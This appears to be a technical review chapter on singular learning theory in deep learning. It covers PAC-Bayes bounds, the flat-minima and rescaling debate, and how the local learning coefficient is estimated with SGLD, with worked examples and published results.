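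For the loss w⁴, the trace is zero, so the expansion predicts no increase in loss however wide Q is. The true average increase under a Gaussian of width σ is 3σ⁴. With a standard normal prior and 10,000 samples, the total penalty is smallest when σ is about 0.054, where it is 2.7 nats, close to the exact value of 2.6 calculated earlier. Even a Gaussian Q therefore recovers the right exponent here if the increase is computed from the actual loss rather than its second derivative, so the error comes from the quadratic expansion and not from the PAC-Bayes argument.

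The extra factor of log n arises because the free energy is the sum of the losses on all n samples, each predicted from the samples before it. If the excess loss at step k is about λ/k, the total excess over n samples is about λ log n. Dividing by n gives the average excess over the whole sequence, about (λ log n)/n, whereas the excess at the end of the sequence is about λ/n.

But the linear bound doesn't guarantee the rate λ log n / n. With t = n, the case that matches Bayesian inference, its last term is C²/8, which doesn't shrink as n grows. *Improved PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Linear Regression* (2019) notes this lack of convergence. With t = √n, the last term vanishes as n grows, but the excess falls only as (λ/2) log n / √n. The log-likelihood is also usually unbounded, so the bound doesn't cover it without further assumptions.

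### A finite-sample bound for singular models

Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, prove a bound with the faster rate. They assume that the random variation in a parameter's excess loss is small whenever its average excess loss is small. Watanabe's condition of relatively finite variance makes a similar demand. Their posterior weights parameters by exp(−ωnL_n), where ω is a small enough positive constant. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average excess loss of parameters drawn from it is at most

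(A/n) [λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + log(2/δ) + C_0].

The constant C_0 doesn't depend on n, and A depends on ω and on the noise. This guarantee holds for a given finite n, whereas Watanabe's λ/n is an equality in the limit, without specifying the sample size at which it becomes accurate.

The guarantee is loose. For regression with predictions between −1 and 1 and noise of variance 1, the formula for A gives at least 144. C_0 can also be large. One of Wang and Yang's applications fills in a d_1 × d_2 matrix using a product of two factors with inner width H. Their estimate of C_0 grows as H²(d_1 + d_2) times a logarithm, whereas λ is at most H(d_1 + d_2)/2. The λ log n term therefore need not dominate at realistic sample sizes.

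For ReLU networks, they combine the bound with an earlier result by Nagayasu and Watanabe that λ is at most half the number of parameters in the smallest ReLU network that computes the true function. Adding layers or units beyond that doesn't raise this limit on λ, although it may raise C_0. The result assumes that a smaller ReLU network generated the data, apart from noise, which is a strong assumption for images or text.

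### The scale on MNIST

Lau and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers and 1,863,690 parameters on the 60,000 training images of MNIST. By sampling weights near the solution, they estimated λ̂ at about 1,000. The formulas then give

λ̂/n ≈ 1,000/60,000 ≈ 0.017 nats,

d/(2n) = 931,845/60,000 ≈ 15.5 nats.

Guessing uniformly among ten digits gives a loss of only 2.3 nats, so the second value is far too high to be a plausible prediction of excess loss, and it is an easy baseline to beat. The formula d/(2n) applies in the limit where samples far outnumber parameters, but here there are 31 parameters for every sample. A count of effective parameters, such as MacKay's γ, would be a fairer comparison.

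Dziugaite and Roy's relative entropies allow a rougher comparison. For Lau and colleagues' network, the leading term of the complexity penalty, λ̂ log n, is about 11,000 nats, while BIC's penalty is about 10 million. Dziugaite and Roy's relative entropy for their network with two layers of 1,200 units is 8,558 nats. The values of 11,000 and 8,558 may be close by coincidence, since the tasks, networks and priors differ and λ̂ log n leaves out the constant term. But Dziugaite and Roy's figure, which comes from a method based on tolerance to noise, is still about 1,500 times smaller than BIC's penalty for the same network.

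None of this tests the λ/n formula. Lau and colleagues got 0.017 by putting an estimate of λ into the formula, and they did not compare the result with a measured excess loss. Their trained networks are single solutions rather than posterior averages, and the excess would have to be measured from the population loss at the minimum, which nobody knows. The estimate of λ was also still rising as they lengthened the sampling runs. A test would need posterior-averaged predictions at several sample sizes, on a task with a known true distribution, and a value of λ obtained independently of those predictions.

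## Flat minima in deep learning and the rescaling objection, 2016 to 2023

Interest in flat minima revived in 2016 because of a problem with training on large batches. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, computes each step from a small random batch of examples. Larger batches let more processors share the work, but practitioners had noticed that networks trained with them did worse on new data. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues argued in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016) that large batches lead to sharper minima.

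They trained each of six networks five times with batches of 256 examples and five times with batches of a tenth of the training set. To measure sharpness, they searched for the highest loss in a small box around the solution, which extended 0.001(|w_i| + 1) to either side of each weight w_i. The score is the increase in loss as a percentage of one plus the loss at the solution.

| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batches | Test accuracy, large batches | Sharpness, small batches | Sharpness, large batches |
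|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, speech | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, photographs in 10 classes | 80.0% | 77.3% | 29 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, photographs in 10 classes | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, photographs in 100 classes | 49.6% | 46.5% | 30 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, photographs in 100 classes | 63.1% | 57.8% | 13 | 422 |

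In all six networks, the large-batch solutions were sharper and less accurate, but the increase in sharpness was a poor predictor of the loss in accuracy. On handwritten digits, sharpness rose about 170-fold and accuracy fell by 0.2 points. In the shallow network with 100 classes, sharpness rose only ninefold and accuracy fell by 3.1 points.

The score depends mainly on the largest curvature, so it doesn't measure volume. Keskar and colleagues also found that the loss around large-batch solutions rose steeply in only about 5% of directions and was relatively flat in most others. Anyone estimating a volume from these observations had to decide how to treat the flat directions.

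### Determinants without the zero eigenvalues

*Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (2017) found that most Hessian eigenvalues are close to zero at the end of training and a few are larger. Some were still negative after long training, so it is unclear whether practical algorithms reach the bottom of a basin. With such eigenvalues, the logarithm of the determinant is either undefined or dominated by numerical error. Researchers who wanted to keep using the determinant modified it in three ways.

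One repair is to drop the eigenvalues that might be zero. Zhang, Saxe and colleagues (2018), in *Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning*, used the Laplace approximation to define the entropy of a minimum as −½ Σ log h_i, divided by the number of parameters. They acknowledged that this definition requires every eigenvalue to be nonzero, which may not hold for deep networks. In their main experiment, they trained a network with 1,320 weights to tell airplanes from cars using 500 photographs. About 10% of the eigenvalues were small negative numbers. They treated the magnitude of the most negative eigenvalue as a guide to the numerical error and ignored every eigenvalue smaller than that. Over 50 runs that all fit the training data, solutions with higher entropy tended to have lower test error.

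Dropping an eigenvalue from the sum is equivalent to setting it to 1. If the threshold is 0.0001, a direction with curvature just above it adds 4.6 to the sum, while one just below it adds nothing. So when a direction flattens enough to cross the threshold, the estimated entropy falls even though the basin has widened. Dropping eigenvalues is therefore safe only when the minima being compared retain the same number of them. Zhang and colleagues' second experiment, on two-layer linear networks, met this condition because the number of training samples fixed the number of nonzero eigenvalues.

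Another repair uses the same number of eigenvalues at every minimum. *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* (2017) estimates the inverse of the basin volume from the product of the Hessian's k largest eigenvalues. It conjectures that the zero eigenvalues correspond to directions along a surface of minima, and the large ones to directions off it. If that is right, the minima are minimally singular and the product estimates the prefactor of V(ε), but only if k equals the rank of the Hessian at every minimum being compared. If one minimum has three curved directions and another has five, their free energies differ by log n, or 9.2 nats with 10,000 samples. The product does not capture this difference if k = 3, and it is zero at the first minimum if k = 5.

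Wu, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Loss Landscapes of Neural Network Models in Solving Partial Differential Equations*, tried the same product on networks that solve differential equations and often got inconsistent results. They point out that the measure relies on the loss being convex and smooth around the minimum, and that the region where this holds could be very small.

The third repair is damping, in which the prior supplies curvature where the loss has none. In *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Smith and Le (2017) used a Gaussian prior with curvature α in every direction. This gives MacKay's penalty of ½ log(1 + nh_i/α) for direction i, so a direction without curvature adds no penalty. The damped eigenvalues also give a count of effective dimensions, such as MacKay's γ. Away from a minimum, where some h_i may be negative, Smith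 and Le sum only over directions with nh_i + α ≥ α. Each term is zero at that cutoff, so the penalty doesn't jump when an eigenvalue crosses it.

They tested the penalty on logistic regression, a single-layer classifier, using 800 images of the digits 0 and 1. With random labels, the evidence computed from the training images always favoured random guessing. With true labels, it favoured the trained model over a range of prior strengths, and the prior strength with the highest evidence also gave the lowest test loss. These results are good support for the evidence as a predictor of test performance in a convex model with 785 parameters. They could not compute the Hessian for deep networks, so they relied on intuition from simple cases.

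Damping treats a direction with zero curvature as flat as far as the prior reaches. This is right for a straight line of minima but wrong for the loss w⁴, where the formula misses the penalty entirely. Lau and colleagues criticize both Smith and Le and Zhang and colleagues for relying on log det H, which they call ill-defined for neural networks. The criticism applies to the undamped determinant but not to Smith and Le's damped version, which is finite. (Smith and Le use "degeneracy" to mean the existence of equivalent minima with their hidden units reordered, not zero eigenvalues.) Zhang and colleagues themselves concluded that singular Hessians need "a more nuanced metric".

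### The same function at any sharpness

A different objection would apply even if the Hessian had no zero eigenvalues. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017), Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues used the rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks to change the sharpness of a solution without changing the function the network computes.

The smallest example has two weights and the loss

L = ½(w_1w_2 − 1)².

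It is the earlier curve of minima ab = 1, with the loss halved. The second derivatives are w_2² and w_1² on the diagonal and 2w_1w_2 − 1 off it. At the minimum (a, 1/a), the Hessian is therefore

[ 1/a²  1 ]
[ 1  a² ]

with trace a² + 1/a² and determinant (1/a²)a² − 1 = 0. The network multiplies its input by w_1w_2, which is 1 at every point of the curve, so its predictions are identical everywhere. The learning coefficient λ is also ½ everywhere, half the number of curved directions.

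The table gives the basin volume inside a ball of radius 0.1 around three of these minima.

| Minimum | Hessian trace | V at ε = 0.0001 | V at ε = 0.000001 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.0040 | 0.00040 | ½ |
| (10, 0.1) | 100 | 0.00057 | 0.000057 | ½ |
| (100, 0.01) | 10,000 | 0.000057 | 0.0000057 | ½ |

In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number s and dividing the next layer's by s leaves the function unchanged. It also divides curvatures in the first layer by s² and multiplies those in the second by s². If some weight in the first layer had positive curvature, a small enough s makes the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large. Dinh and colleagues prove that in deeper networks, if the Hessian has rank r and the smallest layer has k weights, rescaling can raise at least r − k eigenvalues above any chosen bound. For any such minimum,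 there is therefore a sharper one that is equally good. Rescaling can also increase the largest loss in a full-dimensional box around the minimum, which Keskar and colleagues used to measure sharpness. Keskar and colleagues also used a version that searches a random subspace, but Dinh and colleagues could show the same problem there only by changing the parameterization as well.

If nothing restricts the region, its volume can be infinite. In the two-weight example, the part of the low-loss region between w_1 = A and w_1 = eA has area 2√(2ε) for any A. The curve contains infinitely many such stretches, so the total area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues prove that the volume is also infinite for every nonconstant solution of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, so all of the network's minima are equally flat by this measure. The ball in the definition of V(ε) keeps the volume finite, but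 it also makes the volume depend on a.

Zhang and colleagues thought their entropy escaped the rescaling objection because it uses a determinant. A linear change of parameters multiplies det H by the square of the change's determinant, so det H stays the same only if the change preserves volume. Rescaling along the curve w_1w_2 = 1 preserves volume, but the Hessian there has a zero eigenvalue. Once that is removed, the remaining eigenvalue at the point (a, 1/a) is a² + 1/a², which varies along the curve. Zhang and colleagues work through this example later in their paper and ask why entropy nevertheless correlates with test error.

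They answer that ordinary training avoids the lopsided solutions. In a two-layer linear network, gradient descent with small steps keeps the difference between the two layers' squared weight norms constant. With two weights, w_1² − w_2² never changes, so training from a balanced start ends at (1, 1) or (−1, −1), where the trace is 2. Training reaches (10, 0.1) only if the difference is 99.99 at the start. When Zhang and colleagues started their linear networks with very unequal layers, the correlation between entropy and test error weakened, while the correlation between total weight norm and test error did not change. Curvature therefore correlated with test error in these networks largely because training from a balanced start tied it to the weight norm.

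### Why λ does not change

Dinh and colleagues also consider changing the coordinates of the whole parameter space. This does not affect λ if the change is smooth and has a smooth inverse. Lau and colleagues prove this by comparing volumes before and after the change.

Let u = g(w) be the new parameters and give each u the loss of the w it came from. Take a closed ball around the minimum w*. The Jacobian determinant |g′(w)| is continuous there and never zero, because the inverse is smooth. It therefore has a smallest value c_1, which is positive, and a largest value c_2. If Ṽ(ε) is the volume of the low-loss region in the new coordinates, the rule for changing variables in an integral gives

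Ṽ(ε) = ∫ |g′(w)| dw,

where the integral runs over the parameters in the ball with L(w) − L(w*) < ε. Hence

c_1V(ε) ≤ Ṽ(ε) ≤ c_2V(ε).

Now suppose that Ṽ had exponent λ′ and multiplicity m′. For small ε, the ratio Ṽ/V would be close to a constant times ε^(λ′−λ)(−log ε)^(m′−m). Unless λ′ = λ and m′ = m, this goes to zero or infinity as ε goes to zero, but the ratio has to stay between c_1 and c_2. So neither number changes. (The image of a ball is not a ball, but in a small enough neighbourhood of the minimum the shape doesn't affect the exponent.)

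The condition on the inverse is essential. In their one-dimensional illustrations, Dinh and colleagues use changes of the form u = (t² + b)^q t, where t is the distance from a minimum. With b = 0.01 and q = 1, the loss t² becomes about 10,000u² near the minimum, so the curvature rises 10,000-fold and λ stays at ½. With b = 0 and q = −⅓, u is the cube root of t, which is invertible but not smooth at zero. The loss then becomes u⁶, and λ falls from ½ to ⅙ although the model can express the same functions.

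The proof allows the prefactor c to change by any factor between c_1 and c_2, and it also allows V(ε) to change at any fixed ε. In the table above, the first two volumes differ by a factor of seven at both tolerances, and this factor stays the same as ε goes to zero.

Rescaling can change volumes enormously in a real network. Lau and colleagues' MNIST network has 803,840 weights and biases in its first layer and 1,048,576 weights in its second. Doubling the first-layer parameters and halving the second-layer weights leaves the function unchanged, but it multiplies the volume of any region of parameter space by 2^(803,840 − 1,048,576). This lowers the logarithm of the volume by about 170,000 nats, whereas the term λ̂ log n for this network is only about 11,000 nats. Comparing volumes at a fixed tolerance therefore requires a reason to use one set of coordinates rather than another, and a prior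 can supply one.

### The evidence and the prior

Smith and Le use the prior to answer Dinh and colleagues. Rescaling the parameters changes the model unless one also rescales the prior, in which case the evidence stays the same. In the Laplace approximation, the evidence contains the factor φ(ŵ)/√det H. A smooth change of coordinates multiplies the prior density at the minimum by the Jacobian determinant, and it multiplies √det H by the same amount because the first derivatives of the loss are zero there.

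The same step restores the original value of λ in the cube-root example. A prior that is uniform in t has a density proportional to u² in the new coordinate, so Watanabe's rule, with h = 2 and 2k = 6, gives λ = (2 + 1)/6 = ½. Both accounts are therefore invariant under coordinate changes that transform the prior too, and λ is also invariant under smooth changes that don't.

Changing coordinates does not affect the exact evidence, but Smith and Le note that some changes alter its Laplace approximation. They expand around the minimum of the loss plus the prior's penalty, which is the peak of the posterior density. A nonlinear change of coordinates multiplies that density by a factor that varies with position, so the peak can move. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) shows that the peak does not move if one measures density relative to a volume that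 changes with the coordinates.

Moving from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) is a different matter, because both points belong to one model with one prior. Here the formula for a smooth surface of minima applies. It integrates φ/√h along the curve, where h = a² + 1/a² is the nonzero curvature. A small step da along the curve has length √(1 + 1/a⁴) da, and √h equals a√(1 + 1/a⁴), so the square roots cancel:

Z_n ∝ n^(−1/2) ∫ φ(a, 1/a) da/a.

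Curvature cancels out because the low-loss region is narrower where the curve is sharper, but each stretch from a to ea is longer in the same proportion. With a standard normal prior, the posterior favours (1, 1) over (10, 0.1) by a factor of about e^49 for equal stretches of log a, entirely because the prior density is lower where the weights are large.

The rescaling objection shows that raw sharpness is not a property of the function a network computes, but it doesn't affect the Bayesian evidence, which averages over all the equivalent weight settings. It also explains why ranking individual minima by log det H can mislead, since the determinant accounts for how rescaling narrows the region but not for how it lengthens it.

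### Sharpness measures that ignore rescaling

Another response is to redefine sharpness so that rescaling doesn't change it. *ASAM* (2021) does this by scaling each weight's perturbation in proportion to the weight's size and using the highest loss in the resulting region. The corresponding Hessian measure multiplies each second derivative by the sizes of the two weights involved, giving diag(|w|) H diag(|w|). In the two-weight example, this makes every entry 1, so the trace is 2 at every point of the curve. Keskar and colleagues' box is similar, but the 1 in |w_i| + 1 stops it from shrinking in proportion to small weights.

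*A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) uses wᵀHw for the weights of one neuron or layer. For the first weight in the example this is a² × 1/a² = 1, again the same everywhere. In *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020), Petzka, Kamp and colleagues developed a related measure, relative flatness, and derived conditions under which it controls the gap between training and test performance. The data must be representative, in a sense they define, and the network's output must be robust to small changes in its internal features. *FAM* (2023) turned relative flatness into a training penalty. Because the measure needs only one layer, it takes much less computation than one based on the full Hessian.

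*FAM* also objects that ASAM has no theoretical connection to generalization, but *ASAM* does state a generalization bound in terms of its adaptive sharpness. The bound also has a term that depends on the squared norm of the weights. Rescaling changes that norm, so the bound as a whole is not invariant.

A more general approach chooses a metric G, which defines distances in parameter space, and replaces H by G⁻¹H. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* shows that the determinant, trace and eigenvalues of this matrix are the same in all coordinates, provided G is transformed along with the coordinates. This holds even if G is the identity in the original coordinates, but that choice doesn't answer the rescaling objection. The trace is still 2 at (1, 1) and 100 at (10, 0.1), because these are different points in the same coordinates.

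The Fisher information matrix G is a metric that depends on the network's function, but using it to compare minima creates other problems. In a regular model that can represent the true distribution, G equals the Hessian H at the best parameter, so G⁻¹H is the identity and every such minimum gets the same score. In the two-weight example, G has no inverse. Adding a small constant to its diagonal makes it invertible, but the result again depends on *a*.

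Invariance under rescaling also covers fewer reparameterizations than the invariance of λ. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* warns that the adaptive Hessian it uses may still change under other reparameterizations that preserve the function. For example, shifting the origin changes the adaptive curvature of the loss w² at its minimum. The adaptive curvature is zero at w = 0 because the weight is zero, but with v = w + 1 as the parameter, the minimum is at v = 1 and the adaptive curvature is 2.

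None of these measures removes the zero eigenvalues. In the two-weight example, the adaptive Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and 0, so its determinant is zero and, like that of the original Hessian, cannot measure volume. An invariant measure also may not be enough to explain generalization. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) studied two-layer ReLU networks and found that flatness provably implies generalization in some settings, while in others some of the flattest solutions fail to generalize. In some of the settings with such failures, algorithms that minimize sharpness still found solutions that generalize, so something besides flatness must have led them to those solutions.

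### Rescaling layers by eight orders of magnitude

The invariance proof applies to the exact λ, but in practice researchers have only an estimate, λ̂. In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) tested whether the estimate is also invariant. In small ReLU networks, they divided one layer's weights and biases by a factor s and multiplied the next layer's weights by s, varying s over eight orders of magnitude. The estimate stayed constant up to statistical error. Lau and colleagues report the same experiment.

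To estimate λ, they sampled parameters near the solution with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which takes gradient steps with added noise. Rescaling makes this sampling difficult because dividing one layer's weights by s and multiplying the other's by s raises the first layer's curvature by a factor of s² and lowers the second's by the same factor. With s = 1,000, the ratio between the two curvatures changes by a factor of 10¹². The sampler needs steps small enough for the most sharply curved direction, and those steps hardly move the flatter layer.

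Furman and Lau therefore added a preconditioner, a matrix that sets a separate step size for each weight. They set its entries by hand from the known value of s. Both papers print the factors as s² for the first layer and 1/s² for the second, but undoing the rescaling they describe requires the reverse. With the correct factors, the sampler takes the same steps as it would in the original network, expressed in the new weights, except for the term that keeps it close to the solution.

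The test therefore shows that λ̂ is invariant when the sampler is given the rescaling in advance, but not that an ordinary sampler would give the same estimate for two equivalent networks with unknown scales. Furman and Lau say the preconditioner has to be learned adaptively in practice, for which standard methods exist, but they did not test one here.

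## Estimating the learning coefficient in trained networks, 2020 to 2025

The rescaling test relied on an estimate because, as of 2024, nobody had calculated λ for a deep nonlinear network. Attempts to measure λ in deep learning go back to 2020, when Murfet and colleagues estimated it in small networks with ReLU activations or a smooth variant of ReLU. They found that λ increased with the complexity of the true function. They also argued that dividing by the Hessian determinant is inappropriate for networks, and proposed 2λ as the count of effective parameters instead.

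Measuring V(ε) at ever smaller tolerances is infeasible in a million dimensions, but the same exponent, λ, also appears in an average that can be estimated by sampling. Suppose one draws parameters with probability proportional to exp(−nL_n(w)/T), where T acts as a temperature. At higher temperatures, the samples lie further from the minimum and their average total loss nL_n is higher. Raising T by ΔT raises this average by about λΔT, as Murfet and colleagues point out, so λ is a heat capacity in physical terms.

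### An exponent from an average loss

The mathematics comes from Watanabe's paper on the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion, WBIC, which estimates the free energy. Let β = 1/T be the inverse temperature, and define

F(β) = −log ∫ exp(−nβL_n(w)) φ(w) dw.

F(0) is zero and F(1) is the free energy. The derivative F′(β) is the average of nL_n under the tempered posterior, the distribution proportional to exp(−nβL_n(w)) φ(w). The second derivative is minus the variance of nL_n under the same distribution, so F′ always decreases as β rises, unless the loss is constant. By the mean value theorem, there is exactly one β* between 0 and 1 at which

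−log Z_n = E^β*[nL_n(w)],

where E^β is the average at inverse temperature β. The free energy is therefore the average loss at one particular temperature. *Investigation of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2015) calls finding this temperature a challenging task, but Watanabe proved that β* log n approaches 1 as n grows. WBIC is the average of nL_n at β = 1/log n. It needs samples at a single temperature, which makes it much cheaper than older methods that need samples at many.

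A short calculation explains the choice of 1/log n. Leave out sampling noise and suppose that V(t) = ct^λ. Under the tempered posterior, the excess loss t then has a density proportional to t^(λ−1) exp(−nβt). This is a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), so the average of nL_n exceeds its minimum by λ/β. The free energy exceeds the same minimum by λ log n, and the two agree when β = 1/log n. Solving for λ gives

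λ = nβ (E^β[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*)).

The prefactor c cancels, and with it the curvature.

In Watanabe's theorem, sampling noise adds a random term and a bounded remainder to the average. When the model can represent the true distribution, the random term changes the estimate of λ by less than about √(λ/(2 log n)). With 60,000 samples, this is 6.7 for λ = 1,000, or under 1%, and 0.11 for λ = ¼, or nearly half the value being estimated. The remainder's effect on the estimate shrinks only in proportion to 1/log n, and log n is just 11 here.

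WBIC is also an imperfect estimate of the free energy itself. According to *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (2019), its error on a single data set is of order √(log n). *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019) shows that the average of WBIC lacks the term −(m − 1) log log n, so WBIC overestimates the free energy on average when the multiplicity m is above 1.

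Watanabe also gives a version that samples at two temperatures and divides the difference between the average losses by the difference between the temperatures. This doesn't require the loss at the minimum, but it takes more sampling.

### Keeping the samples near one solution

Estimating the global learning coefficient requires a sampler that can find the best minima anywhere in parameter space. In 2023, Lau and colleagues avoided this requirement by estimating the local learning coefficient λ(w*) around a solution that training had already found. Their 2025 version extends the tests to much larger networks.

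In place of the ball in the definition, the sampler uses a softer restriction, a Gaussian pull towards w*, and draws from the density proportional to

exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²).

From here on, γ means the strength of this pull and not MacKay's number of well-measured parameters. The estimator is

λ̂(w*) = nβ (E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*)), with β = 1/log n,

where E is the average over this density.

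In practice, researchers use the trained weights in place of w*. Their training loss is usually lower than that of the population minimum, because training also fits the noise. Watanabe warns against this substitution in singular models, where the difference in nL_n stays bounded but can be much larger than d/2. The estimator multiplies this difference by β, so the resulting error in λ̂ vanishes, but only as fast as 1/log n.

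To draw the samples, Lau and colleagues use SGLD, which starts at w* and repeats the update

w ← w − (η/2)[nβ∇L_b(w) + γ(w − w*)] + noise,

where L_b is the loss on a small random batch of examples, η is the step size, and the noise is Gaussian with variance η in every direction. The gradient pulls the parameters back towards low loss while the noise pushes them away. The estimate is the average rise in loss along the path, multiplied by nβ.

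Small batches reduce the computation per step, but the samples are no longer guaranteed to follow the intended distribution. Furman and Lau therefore compared SGLD with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), which uses all the data at each step and rejects some steps to correct for numerical error. On a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units and data sets of 100 to 100,000 examples, the two methods gave similar estimates, and SGLD was much faster on the large data sets. The exact λ of this network is unknown, so the comparison shows only that using small batches had little effect on the estimates.

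### What the estimator returns on a quadratic basin

If the loss near w* is a quadratic bowl, one can calculate λ̂ exactly. In coordinates along the Hessian's eigenvectors, the excess loss is ½Σh_iu_i², and the sampled density is proportional to

exp(−½ Σ (nβh_i + γ)u_i²).

Each u_i is then an independent Gaussian variable with variance 1/(nβh_i + γ), provided that this is positive. Putting these variances into the average loss gives

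λ̂ = ½ Σ nβh_i/(nβh_i + γ).

The sum has the same form as MacKay's number of well-measured parameters, with nβ in place of n and γ in place of the prior curvature α. It equals MacKay's count for a prior with α = γ log n.

Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, revived this count for deep learning under the name effective dimensionality. For a matrix with eigenvalues a_i and a constant z > 0, they define it as

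N_eff = Σ a_i/(a_i + z).

So on a quadratic basin, λ̂ is exactly half the effective dimensionality of nβH with z = γ.

The following table gives each direction's contribution to λ̂ for a bowl with five parameters and 10,000 samples.

| Curvature h_i | γ = 0.01 | γ = 1 | γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.494 |
| 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.495 | 0.260 |
| 0.001 | 0.495 | 0.260 | 0.005 |
| 0.00001 | 0.260 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
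| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **λ̂** | **1.76** | **1.26** | **0.76** |

The exact λ is 2, since four directions are curved. The estimate is lower because the pull makes directions with little curvature contribute almost nothing, and each hundredfold increase in γ does this to about one more direction. Such small contributions can still matter in a large network, where a million directions like the fourth would add about 5,400 to λ̂ at γ = 1.

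Maddox and colleagues used effective dimensionality to study double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as a network gets wider. Among image networks with nearly zero training loss, effective dimensionality closely followed test loss, and wider networks had lower values despite having more parameters. They computed only the leading eigenvalues, reasoning that the rest contribute little. They compared only models with the same parameterization, because rescaling the parameters changes the Hessian.

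Murfet and colleagues consider this measure, among others, inappropriate for singular models. But like Smith and Le's damped penalty, it stays finite when some curvatures are zero. The quadratic formula also makes their criticism easier to test. With the same n, β and γ for both measures and accurate sampling, λ̂ can differ from half the effective dimensionality only if the loss isn't quadratic at the distances the sampler reaches. With γ = 1, these distances are about 0.01 in the direction with curvature 8 and about 1 in a flat direction, so departures from the quadratic are more likely to show in the flat directions.

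For the loss w⁴, with 10,000 samples and no sampling noise, the estimate λ̂ is 0.25 when γ is 0.01 or 1, which agrees with the exact learning coefficient, λ = ¼. At γ = 100, the estimate falls to 0.10. The Hessian is zero at the minimum, so the effective dimensionality is zero for every γ.

When λ̂ and half the effective dimensionality differ, λ̂ is not always closer to λ. For the loss 0.01w² + w⁴, the exact λ is ½, because the quadratic term dominates at small enough tolerances. With 10,000 samples and γ = 1, half the effective dimensionality is 0.48, but λ̂ is about 0.30 because the quartic term still matters at the sampled distances.

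### Tests on models with known coefficients

Lau and colleagues first tested the estimator on two-parameter models that multiply an input x by a product of powers of the parameters, such as w_1w_2². The true output was zero, and each data set had 1,000 samples. They compared SGLD with a more careful sampling method, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), over ten repetitions.

| Multiplier of x | Exact λ | λ − βν | MCMC estimate (s.d.) | SGLD estimate (s.d.) |
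|---|---|---|---|---|
| w_1 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.43 (0.12) | 0.47 (0.13) |
| w_1w_2 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.33 (0.15) | 0.32 (0.14) |
| w_1w_2² | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.19 (0.11) | 0.14 (0.12) |
| w_1w_2³ | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.12 (0.04) | 0.11 (0.07) |

All the estimates are too low on average, partly because of sampling noise. Lau and colleagues quote a formula of Watanabe's that gives the average excess training loss of a sampled parameter as (λ − βν)/(nβ), where ν is the singular fluctuation. In this experiment they subtracted the loss at the true parameter, so the expected estimate is λ − βν. The third column shows this value, calculated from their MCMC estimates of ν, and it is close to most of the MCMC results.

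The exception is w_1w_2, which has multiplicity 2. The logarithm in its volume formula makes the low-loss region shrink more slowly than √ε at any finite tolerance, which lowers the estimate by roughly another 0.1. The estimator therefore makes w_1w_2 look more degenerate than w_1, although their learning coefficients are equal.

Lau and colleagues aimed mainly to rank different minima correctly. The averages for w_1w_2² and w_1w_2³ are in the right order, but the standard deviations are so large that a single run could easily reverse them. They also returned to the example in which an isolated point with λ = ¼ competes with a line of minima with λ = ½. Over 500 repetitions, the estimates clustered around these exact values.

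Deep linear networks allow a much larger test because Aoyagi's formula gives their λ exactly. Furman and Lau generated networks of random depth and width in six size classes, three of which appear below.

| Approximate parameters | Hidden layers | Layer widths | Samples | SGLD steps | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 2–5 | 5–50 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 99 |
| 1 million | 5–20 | 100–1,000 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 99 |
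| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 54 |

The experiments drew the true weights at random and reduced the rank of each weight matrix with probability one half. They set γ = 1 and averaged over only the last tenth of each run. The estimates followed the exact values closely across all six classes, whether the sampler started from the true weights or from weights found by ordinary training.

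This is the best evidence that the estimator works at scale, but the comparison isn't exact. Aoyagi's formula gives the global λ, which is the smallest value at any of the best minima, whereas the sampler measures λ near one of them. Furman and Lau expected the two to be close but did not know whether they were. They can differ, for example, in a network with two 100 × 100 matrices whose product has rank 50, where the global λ is 4,687.5.

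| Minimum | Half the Hessian's rank | Local λ |
|---|---|---|
| One matrix of rank 50, the other of full rank | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Both matrices of rank 50 | 3,750 | 4,687.5 |

At the first minimum, an invertible matrix lets small changes to the other matrix alter the product in all 10,000 ways, so the minimum is minimally singular. An estimator that returned the correct local value there would appear 7% too high compared with the global value. At the second minimum, typical matrices of rank 50 leave a 50 × 50 block of each free to move away from zero. The product of these two blocks affects the loss only at fourth order. It adds 937.5 to λ and nothing to the Hessian's rank.

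The random networks include minima of both kinds, so comparing λ̂ with the local λ and the effective dimensionality at each minimum would show directly whether the estimator detects degeneracy that the Hessian misses. Furman and Lau compared λ̂ only with the global λ. They also acknowledge that nobody can check the estimator's accuracy on nonlinear networks until exact values are known.

### How estimates go wrong

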